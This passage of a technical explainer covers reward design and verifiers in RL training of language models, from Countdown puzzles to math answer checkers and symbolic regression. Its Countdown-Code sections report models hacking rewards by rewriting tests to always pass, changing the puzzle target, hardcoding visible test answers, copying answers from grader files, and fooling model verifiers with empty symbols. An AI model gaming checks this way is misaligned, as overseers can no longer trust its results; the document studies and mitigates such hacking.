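- Another rewarded closeness in structure. A solver listed every correct expression for each puzzle, and the reward depended on how many parts of the policy's expression tree differed from the nearest correct one. A single wrong operation earned about 0.4.
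- A third project had the model write its calculation as a short program. It gave half of the reward for reaching the target and the rest for valid format, code that parsed and ran, and correct use of the numbers.

Each project compared its reward with the ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with one response per puzzle, then the percentage for which at least one of 16 responses was correct.

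| Partial credit for | One response: ordinary → partial credit | Any of 16: ordinary → partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in value | 41.2 → 50.4 | 63.6 → 62.0 |
| Closeness in structure | 57.8 → 54.0 | 72.7 → 77.4 |
| Stages of a program | 55.1 → 61.3 | 78.0 → 72.0 |

In every project, one score rose and the other fell. Credit for value and for program stages made the single response more accurate but made the 16 responses more alike, so extra attempts helped less. Credit for structure had the opposite effect, and the policy tried a wider range of equations.

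The structure and program projects each used only 50 test puzzles, so their differences at 16 responses amount to about three puzzles. In the structure project's repeat test on 400 new puzzles, the single-response scores were almost equal (28.6% and 28.1%), but the advantage at 16 responses remained, at 3.75 points. The program project changed the answer format along with the reward, so its gain may not come from partial credit.

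The structure reward was the only one tested on five-number puzzles. The ordinary reward averaged about 0.1 throughout training, which means that the policy learned to write well-formed answers but almost never correct ones. Credit for structure preserved some training signal, but accuracy rose only to 0.98%, from 0.41% before reinforcement learning. The structure reward is also less simple than the original check, because the solver has to find every correct answer first. The verifier therefore uses an answer key, although no person wrote it.

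Evidence from another task helps explain the mixed results. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to write search queries. With a binary reward, only 6.5% of groups contained responses with different rewards. A more detailed reward based on the search results raised this to 41.4%. According to the paper, a detailed reward gives GRPO more groups to learn from, but what the reward measures determines what the policy learns.

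Partial credit also gives the policy more to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component added to a reward is another possible target for reward hacking. The student who rewarded structure first gave credit to any expression that parsed, and the policy learned to answer "1+1". The student then limited the credit to expressions that used exactly the numbers in the puzzle.

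## Countdown-Code: when the model can edit the checker

In ordinary Countdown training, the policy supplies only an expression, and the training software holds the numbers, the target and the checking rule. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study by Muhammad Khalifa, Zohaib Khan and colleagues at the University of Michigan, gives the policy write access to all three.

Each prompt contains two short Python files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. `test.py` holds a checking function with nearly the same rules as TinyZero's. The policy returns both files, and the training software runs the returned test on the returned problem. An honest response fills in the blank and copies the rest, but a response that changes the target or replaces the test with one that always passes earns the same reward.

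The arrangement imitates coding agents, which can often write to both a program and its tests.

### Two rewards for one response

The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. Training uses this reward plus a basic format reward. The *true reward* is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers use it only for measurement. A response counts as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

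In most programming tasks, nobody can compute the true reward exactly, because a program that passes every available test may still be wrong. In Countdown, simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is correct, so the researchers can count hacked responses without asking people or another model to judge them. The count misses any flaw that both checks share. For example, the supplied test has the same character filter as TinyZero's, so an answer that exploits floor division would probably be counted as honest.

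### Most models did not find the loophole alone

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly by GRPO on 4,000 puzzles. Only Qwen2.5-3B and the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six became better at the arithmetic, although hacking would have earned them the same reward.

If a model never edits the test or the problem, the loophole has no effect on its training. A training run without such edits is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is secure, since a different model, or the same model after different preparation, may make them.

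### Cheating inherited from a teacher

Developers often prepare a small model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on responses from a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 responses and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these (roughly 190) passed only because o4-mini had tampered with the files. It sometimes did this when it couldn't find a solution.

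Filtering by outcome is common, but this filter relied on the proxy reward. It removed o4-mini's honest failures and kept its dishonest successes.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on this data and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of them started with hacking rates near zero.

| Model | Hacking after RL alone | Hacking after fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | not learned | 96.3% |
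| Qwen3-8B | not learned | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | not learned | learned, but more slowly |
| Llama-3.2-3B | not learned | under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | not learned | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not learned | near zero |

GRPO can reinforce a hack even if it starts out rare. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the same data, hacked in 4.7% of its responses before reinforcement learning began. If that rate were the same for every puzzle, about a third of all groups of eight would contain at least one hacked response. The same hack also works on every puzzle, whereas each puzzle needs its own honest solution.

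The small models needed more examples of cheating. In the paper's first version, Khalifa and colleagues removed honest responses from the data until cheating made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. Hacking emerged reliably even at 5%. But removing honest responses also shrank the dataset, to fewer than 4,000 responses at 5%, so having fewer honest examples might have contributed. The revised paper varies the share of cheating at a fixed dataset size, and still concludes that a very small share can lead to hacking in models that are otherwise resistant to it.

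The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. The researchers updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. Size and training method therefore changed together. Llama-3.1-8B was also resistant despite its size.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar inheritance in policies trained to answer science questions, with a language model grading the answers against a list of criteria. One policy first learned from responses that a teacher had written to satisfy those criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its responses contained phrases such as claims to be correct or compliant. When the grader was told to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A policy prepared by a different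 form of distillation, in which the student learns from its own responses, used such phrases in only 1.7% of its responses.

### Changing the test or changing the problem

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. Countdown-Code permits both. A policy can rewrite the reward function in `test.py`, or edit `solution.py` so that the unchanged function checks an easier problem.

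How a model cheated depended on its training. Models that had first imitated o4-mini rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone changed the problem. A model that misses the target can pass just by changing the target, which may be why these models found this method without examples to imitate.

The paper prints two models' responses to the same puzzle, which asks for an expression that makes 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without a teacher, tried three combinations and suggested that the target might be unreachable. It then changed the target to 175, the value of its last attempt. Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned from the teacher, wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, although its visible reasoning included only a few attempts. It left the expression empty and changed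 the test to accept anything.

In the first of these responses, the verifier worked correctly. The test was intact, and 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 does equal 175. The reward was wrong because the policy had chosen the problem, and a sound rule can't prevent that if the policy controls what the rule is applied to.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. The model is asked for "the edited versions" of both files, told that only a passing test earns a reward, and never forbidden to change the test. But the wording cannot explain all of it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the task with instructions to return the test unchanged. Qwen2.5-3B was first fine-tuned on demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating, and after ordinary RLVR it still hacked more than 96% of the time.

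### Transfer to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues next tested whether the habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They showed each model up to three of an exercise's tests and hid the others. If a program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, a language model judged whether the program was an exploit or had an ordinary bug. This judge's agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

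Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be exploits rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41% over the same training. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on LeetCode problems, which are harder.

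The exploits also took a new form. One program that was supposed to compute a sum of squares instead contained the answers to the two visible tests and returned 0 for any other input. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general tendency to exploit proxy rewards.

The programming prompts, however, closely followed the Countdown-Code format, with the same two files and much of the same wording. Ward and colleagues tested their Countdown-trained model on LeetCode problems. In the familiar format, it hacked 39.6% of responses, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. They also tried five prompts that differed more from the training format. The trained model still hacked more often with one of them, which let it see the tests but not edit them. With the other four, the two models' rates were within about two points of each other. The learned hacking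 can take a new form, but it seems to depend heavily on a familiar setting.

### What the remedies cost

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. In one, *inoculation prompting*, they told the model during training to exploit the loophole and removed that instruction afterward, so that the model would associate hacking with the instruction. All the remedies brought hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed greatly.

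| Remedy | Honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to modify the test | fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for hacked responses | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating from the teacher's data | reached about 78%, the highest |

Cleaning the data required computing the true reward once for each teacher response. This takes very little work in Countdown. For tasks where nobody can compute the true reward, the developer would need another way to detect cheating in the teacher's responses.

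The penalty subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of a hacked response, and larger penalties worked better. This may be because GRPO scores each response relative to its group. Suppose four of eight responses solve the puzzle, three fail and one is hacked. With a penalty of 0.25, the hacked response is still above the group's average and gets an advantage of +0.33. With a penalty of 0.75, its advantage is −0.59. But if the other seven all fail, the hacked response gets +2.65 with either penalty, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the reward. A partial penalty therefore discourages hacking only on puzzles that the policy can sometimes solve without hacking. This fits a finding in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) that adding easier problems can reduce hacking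 in a coding task with editable tests.

Penalties also depend on detecting the hacks. In Countdown-Code, every hack requires an edit, so a program can catch them all by comparing the returned files with the originals. Ward and colleagues tested a detector that recognized only tests rewritten to pass trivially. Penalizing these rewrites eliminated them, so the detector found no hacking, but the policy had learned to delete the rule about using each number once and did so in about 26% of its responses. The result was similar at every penalty size they tried.

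The researchers' own remedy leaves the reward unchanged. A response flagged by the detector updates only a separate set of added parameters, which the researchers delete after training. The final model hacked 1.6% of the time. In a version of the task without editable files, it solved 79.2% of puzzles, up from 60.2% before reinforcement learning. Deleting the parameters can remove useful skills, and in the smaller experiments, models trained this way often solved fewer tasks than models trained with a penalty.

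Damani and colleagues used the demonstrations instead of a detector. They trained a second model, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations, and multiplied the proxy reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response was a demonstration. Suppose hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations but 90% of the policy's passing responses. An ideal discriminator would then give a hacked response a score of 0.1 and an honest one 0.9, so a hack earns less reward as hacking becomes more common. In the experiment, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. By contrast, GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a saved copy of the policy didn't prevent hacking at any strength they tested. One likely reason is that the saved copy had learned from demonstrations that included cheating.

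### Taking the checker out of reach

The most direct fix is to take only the expression from the response and check it with stored copies of the numbers, target and test. This turns Countdown-Code back into ordinary Countdown and requires no detector. The researchers left the file editable to study what would happen, so the 96% rate doesn't estimate how often RLVR goes wrong in practice.

Software agents must edit files to do their work, which makes the separation harder to maintain. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training such agents, describes restoring protected test files so that an agent's changes to them could not affect the score. Some agents still got the reward without doing the work, either by retrieving the correct fix from the project's version history or by copying working code from leftover build files. The developers then removed those sources.

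*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the newest from late 2025. It gave them multi-step tasks with access to tools and files, and recorded six kinds of exploit, including tampering with evaluation code. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had more conventional training, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' training differed in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

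Simple restrictions on the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. One restriction removed access to a folder of the grader's files, from which OpenAI's o3 had copied answers. Without that access, o3 solved the same task without copying. Some models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often, much as o4-mini had tampered with puzzles it couldn't solve.

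## Mathematical answers compared with a reference answer

A Countdown prompt contains the number that the answer must equal, but most mathematics questions don't state their result. The verifier therefore needs a reference answer and has to check whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. One value can have many written forms, and a checker that compares only the text will reject most of them.

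### Equal answers that look different

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected and sorts the causes into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The table combines some of its examples with two from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and adds two simple ones.

| Reference answer | Policy's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
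| 1/2 | 0.5 | fraction or decimal |
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | order of terms |
| (a + 5)(b + 2) | ab + 2a + 5b + 10 | factored or expanded |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | power or root |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | interval or inequality |
| the number of ways to choose 4 of n | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | symbol or formula |
| π/4 | 45° | radians or degrees |

Whether an answer counts as correct sometimes depends on the question. Xu and colleagues' taxonomy also includes a case where the answer is 1.3% and the reference is 1.27%. The answer is right if the question allows rounding and wrong if it asks for two decimal places.

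Equality can also be too weak a test. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 1, the reference answer is (x − 1)(x + 1). A checker that tests only equality will also reward a policy that copies x² − 1 from the question without factoring it, because the two expressions are equal.

### From a response to a verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is an open-source checker from a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It relies on SymPy, a Python library that stores a formula as a tree and applies the rules of algebra to it. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a markup language in which 1/2 is `\frac{1}{2}` and `\boxed{}` draws a box around the final answer. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the response ends with `$\boxed{0.5}$`:

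1. **Extraction.** Math-Verify searches the response with text patterns, starting with the most specific answer format. If a pattern matches more than once, it tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can parse, in this case 0.5.
2. **Parsing.** It removes units and formatting commands, repairs common slips such as `\frac13`, and converts the result into a SymPy expression.
3. **Comparison.** It compares the two answers as text, then as trees, then as numbers to a set precision. It can also ask SymPy to simplify the difference between them and check whether 0 remains. Sets, intervals, inequalities and matrices have their own rules.

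The numeric comparison can show that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but not that (a + 5)(b + 2) equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10, because the letters have no values. SymPy has to multiply out the product, after which every term in the difference between the two expressions cancels.

Each stage can fail. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors by an older checker that expected a fixed closing sentence. The checker found no answer in a response that gave a boxed 5, parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. The company rescored 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems with Math-Verify, and scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old checker couldn't extract their boxed answers.

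According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), Math-Verify can misjudge problems with several answers, and parsing the reference answer directly can change the expression. Math-Verify also removes units, so "10 cm" becomes 10. This helps when the policy leaves out the unit, but if "10 m" also becomes 10, Math-Verify will accept it when the correct answer is "10 cm".

Hugging Face recommends stricter settings for training than for testing, with the repair of malformed LaTeX switched off during training. A model should get credit on a test for knowing the answer even if its LaTeX is malformed, but the training reward should teach it to write valid answers.

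Math-Verify also treats its two inputs differently. If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the policy writes 1 < x < 2, it rejects the answer so that a policy can't get a reward by copying an unsolved inequality from the question. It accepts the interval when the reference is the inequality. This safeguard works only if the calling program passes the reference first. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* includes a warning about the order. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* passes the policy's answer first, which reverses the rule, so Math-Verify accepts the copied inequality.

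PyTorch's function compares the answers as text if Math-Verify is missing or raises an error. It deletes spaces and commas before comparing them, so 1,000 matches 1000, but the list "1,2" also matches the number 12.

### When 10,001 passes for 10,000

The Countdown checkers allow for rounding errors with a fixed tolerance. Many checkers of mathematical answers instead use a *relative* tolerance $t$, which grows with the numbers. They accept an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ when

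$$|a-b| \le t\,|b|$$

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a cascade of three checks: identical text, numeric equality with a tolerance of $t$ = 0.0001, and symbolic equality in SymPy. The permitted numeric error grows with the reference answer. It is 0.05 for a reference of 500, so 501 fails, but exactly 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. For a reference of one million, any answer within 100 passes.

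Xin gave the cascade 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected every answer whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold and depends on how many large reference answers the test contains.

A smaller relative tolerance still accepts wrong whole numbers when the reference answer is large enough. *(Math) Evalution*, a checker from the Hong Kong research group HKUST NLP, and the similar library symeval both default to a relative tolerance of 0.000000001, which accepts an error of 1 once the reference reaches a billion. Comparing whole numbers exactly avoids this problem.

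A policy can't easily exploit this error, since its answer must already be within 0.01% of the right one. But off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, and the cascade would reward them when the answer is large.

### Why no program can decide every case

In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether two expressions are equal. The expressions in his theorem are built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and absolute value, with one function allowed inside another. Deciding whether A equals B is the same as deciding whether A − B is 0 for every x. The proof uses the fact that sin πx is 0 exactly when x is a whole number. This lets an expression encode whether a given equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can decide for every equation.

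The theorem doesn't rule out deciding equality for narrower classes of expressions, such as polynomials. Two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients agree after expansion, so a program can always check this. Many school and competition answers are plain numbers or polynomials, and for these a checker's practical limits are the quality of its simplifier and the time it has. According to symeval's documentation, SymPy's calculations can take extremely long, so the library sets a time limit. If the limit expires on a correct answer and the verifier returns 0, this is a false negative.

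A checker can also replace the variables with random numbers and compare the results. If the two values clearly differ at one point, the expressions are not equal. Matching values usually don't prove that the expressions are equal, but two polynomials of degree at most $d$ in one variable are identical if they agree at $d+1$ different points. Exact calculations at three values of p are therefore enough to prove that (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3 are equal.

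Other expressions have no such guarantee. √(x²) and x agree at every positive number, and sin πx agrees with 0 at every whole number, so the sample must include negative numbers and fractions. Even a good sample won't distinguish x from x + 10⁻¹⁵ if the tolerance is larger than 10⁻¹⁵. It also almost certainly won't distinguish (x² − 1)/(x − 1) from x + 1, because they differ only at x = 1, where the first is undefined.

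### Xin's audit of four checkers

Xin's audit, from September 2026, measures false negatives without asking anyone to judge the answers. It applies 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Many rules can't change the meaning, such as adding a final period or writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`. If a checker is supposed to handle such a rewrite but rejects it, the rejection is necessarily a false negative. Other rules, such as adding 1, make the answer wrong to expose false positives.

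The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations: the SymPy cascade, a text-cleaning program derived from *DeepSeekMath*, Math-Verify set to read LaTeX, and Math-Verify set to read plain expressions. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is claimed to handle. The last column, calculated from Xin's figures, scores all four on the same 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

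| Configuration | Returned a verdict | Accepted, claimed kinds only | Accepted, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cleaning | 100% | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The text cleaner leads because of how the verifiers were scored. It isn't claimed to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every rewrite of those kinds. The cascade returned no result for some equivalent rewrites and accepted all the others. In training, the effect of a missing result depends on the surrounding software. For example, CAMEL-AI's code reports an error when it can't parse an answer, so the trainer can discard the response instead of counting it as wrong.

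Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break. Half of the rewrites were whitespace or punctuation changes, which inflates their share of the failures, but the configuration still rejected 37.2% of them and only about 3% of the others. Trimming the text before parsing would be a far easier repair than writing a better LaTeX grammar.

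These acceptance rates probably understate how well Math-Verify works in practice. Xin describes LaTeX extraction as the library's default, but Hugging Face documents the default as a combination of LaTeX and plain expressions, and recommends that combination for reading a model's answers. The audit also added stray periods and line breaks more often than policies do.

### How rules perform on real answers

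Huang and colleagues tested checkers on answers written by language models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two answers to each question, and had GPT-4o label the 8,000 answers by comparing them with the references. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based checkers had precision of at least 0.99, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. Their recall averaged from 0.86, for a checker that mostly compares text, to 0.93 for Math-Verify. Their false-negative rate, the share of correct answers they rejected, was therefore between 7% and 14% on average.

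Recall was lower on harder datasets and for stronger models, which can solve questions whose answers are harder to compare. On a dataset of general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Unit conversion is one difficulty there, since a rule must treat 3 hours and 180 minutes as the same answer.

Xu and colleagues examined only rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and scored them with Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, which rejected about 226,000 correctly formatted answers. Two language models, judging separately, both labeled 87,000 of these (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mislabeled.

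The paper's abstract describes the false negatives as over 38% of model-generated responses, but that figure is their share of the rejected responses. They make up less than 9% of all the responses, which number about a million. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' figures.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the most common cause of errors was ordinary language in the reference or the answer, followed by formatting and notation. In one example, the reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the model's answer is "odd". Xin's rewrites rarely test this kind of difference, which explains why the main causes differ between the two audits. Better text cleaning would fix the errors that Xin found, but many of those that Xu and colleagues found require a checker that can interpret ordinary language.

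### Letting a model recheck the rejections

A language model can compare answers that no rule covers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model converted between π/4 and 45° and accepted the answer. But models accept more wrong answers than rules do. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no incorrect answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

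A *hybrid verifier* runs the rules first and asks the model only about the answers they reject. If the rules have recall $R$ and the model accepts a share $m$ of the correct answers that they missed, the recall of the hybrid is

$$R + (1-R)\,m$$

Math-Verify's recall was 0.935 on answers to questions from the DeepScaleR dataset. Huang and colleagues found that adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised recall to 0.968, by recovering about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, but lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986. For every 1,000 correct answers, the combined verifier therefore rewarded about 33 more of them than Math-Verify alone, and about nine more wrong answers.

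Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, for the same job by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labeled examples. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input, and outputs only "True" or "False". A version that reasoned first performed about as well, but training a policy with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

The table compares policies trained with rules alone to policies trained with a hybrid. Each score is an average over several mathematics benchmarks, except in the third row, which gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

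| Study | Policy | Training questions | Rules | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | general science | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | 57.2 | 60.0 |

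The extra computation was modest. Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 25.7% to the training time on DeepScaleR, and TinyV added 6%.

TinyV's gains are narrower than its averages suggest. Xu and colleagues built one of the four benchmarks from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, though Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose by 1.6. The training questions also came from those on which the rules had rejected correct answers, so TinyV would probably have less to correct in an ordinary dataset.

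*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model verifier matters more when answers are hard to check. The choice between a rule-based verifier and a model verifier made less difference with DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers.

### When the policy fools the second checker

A hybrid verifier rewards any answer that either its rules or its model accepts, so the rules give no protection when the model wrongly accepts an answer. Huang and colleagues saw this happen after fine-tuning their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on examples that matched GPT-4o's verdicts. The fine-tuning had improved the verifier's results on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, raising its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

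It was the worse of the two in training. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the policy's rewards jumped, but its accuracy on the same responses, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as `{`, or with long meaningless text. Even the best saved version of the policy scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. When trained on the Skywork-OR1 questions, the policy scored 55.5, below the 58.7 from rules alone, and when trained on the science questions, it ended slightly below the untrained model.

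Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 questions. Answers made of empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned verifier 29.5% of the time and the original version 23.6% of the time, even though no policy had exploited the original during training. The researchers suggest their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics accepted 18.9% of the empty-symbol answers.

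The exception was xVerify, a family of small verifiers that other researchers had trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The main kinds of attack succeeded at most 1.1% of the time against the two versions tested. Huang and colleagues argue that a verifier that reasons in text gives an attacker more to influence, because a fake answer that opens with a claim to be correct can steer the reasoning that follows. xVerify was also more accurate than most of the other models, and its 3-billion-parameter version recovered 78% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed.

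When they trained a policy with this version as the second checker, the training rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 20.4% for the best of the earlier hybrids. The exam has 30 questions, so the difference is less than half a question. The stronger evidence for xVerify is that accuracy was still rising at step 550, after the policy with the fine-tuned verifier had begun to collapse. TinyV also answers without reasoning, but Huang and colleagues did not attack it.

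## Equations checked by data, by a solver or by their printed form

In the mathematics questions above, an expression was the answer to a problem that someone had already solved. In three other tasks, the goal is the equation itself. The policy has to fit a formula to a table of data, turn a word problem into a model that a solver can run, or copy a formula from an image. A program can check the result in each task, but it can accept an equation that isn't the one the user needed.

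### Formulas that fit data

*Symbolic regression* is the search for a short formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary curve fitting adjusts the constants in a formula that a person has chosen, while symbolic regression must find the form of the formula as well. A common measure of fit is the normalized mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

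where $y_i$ is a measured value, $\hat y_i$ is the formula's prediction for it, and $\bar y$ is the average of the measured values. A perfect formula scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. The calculation uses only the data, so nobody has to know the right formula.

This kind of reward is older than RLVR. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. The method is now available in the software package Deep Symbolic Optimization. The network marks where constants belong, and the reward function fits their values before scoring the formula. The reward is 1/(1 + √NMSE), so a perfect formula scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0.5. *EGG-SR* (2025) describes 1/(1 + NMSE), without the square root, as the typical choice.

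In 100 runs on each of 12 standard test formulas, the network found the exact formula 83.6% of the time, compared with 60.1% for genetic programming, the traditional method of mutating and recombining formulas. Much of the success came from training only on the best-scoring formulas in each batch. When the researchers trained the network to raise its average reward instead, the rate fell to 46.7%. Results also varied greatly between formulas, from x³ + x² + x, which the network always found, to x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y, which it never found.

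Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, used GRPO to train a language model for the same task. The model writes code to examine the data, submits formulas to a tool that fits the constants and reports the error, and revises its formulas over as many as 20 turns. The reward depends on the average percentage error $s$ of the best formula it tried, measured on data points that the model hasn't seen:

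$$R = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\log s_{\max} - \log s}{\log s_{\max} - \log s_{\mathrm{goal}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

With $s_{\max}$ at 100% and $s_{\mathrm{goal}}$ at 0.1%, an error of 10% earns a reward of 1/3, an error of 1% earns 2/3, and an error of 0.1% or less earns 1. A smaller error here means a better answer to the task, unlike closeness to the target in Countdown. The imperfect formulas in a group will usually earn different rewards.

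The researchers trained the model on 1,024 problems, with data generated from invented equations. They tested it on 129 other problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. A problem counted as solved if, after the worst 5% of predictions were discarded, all the rest were within 1% of the true value. Training raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 32.3% to 40.9%. A reward with five fixed levels raised it only to 37.2%.

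### Two laws, one set of points

A formula can fit the data very well and still be the wrong law. For example, the force pulling a pendulum back toward the center is proportional to the sine of its angle. Suppose the data cover angles from 0 to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The table compares three formulas under the reward that Xia and colleagues used.

| Formula | Average error, 0 to 0.5 radians | Reward | Value at 3 radians |
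|---|---|---|---|
| sin x (the true law) | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| x − x³/6 | about 0.01% | 1 | −1.5 |
| x | about 1.4% | 0.62 | 3 |

The second formula earns the full reward, although it is badly wrong at large angles. Testing on held-out points doesn't help if they come from the same range as the rest. A stricter error limit would separate the first two formulas only if the measurements were accurate to better than 0.01%. Measurements at larger angles would separate them easily.

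Xia and colleagues measured how often a formula fits the data but is not the true equation. They also ran their system with larger models that they had not trained, and checked whether each formula was equivalent to the equation behind the data. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the system fitted 63.6% of the problems to within 1% but found the true equation in only 7.0%, so about nine in ten of its well-fitting formulas were wrong. With two other models, it fitted just under half of the problems and found the true equation in 7% to 8%.

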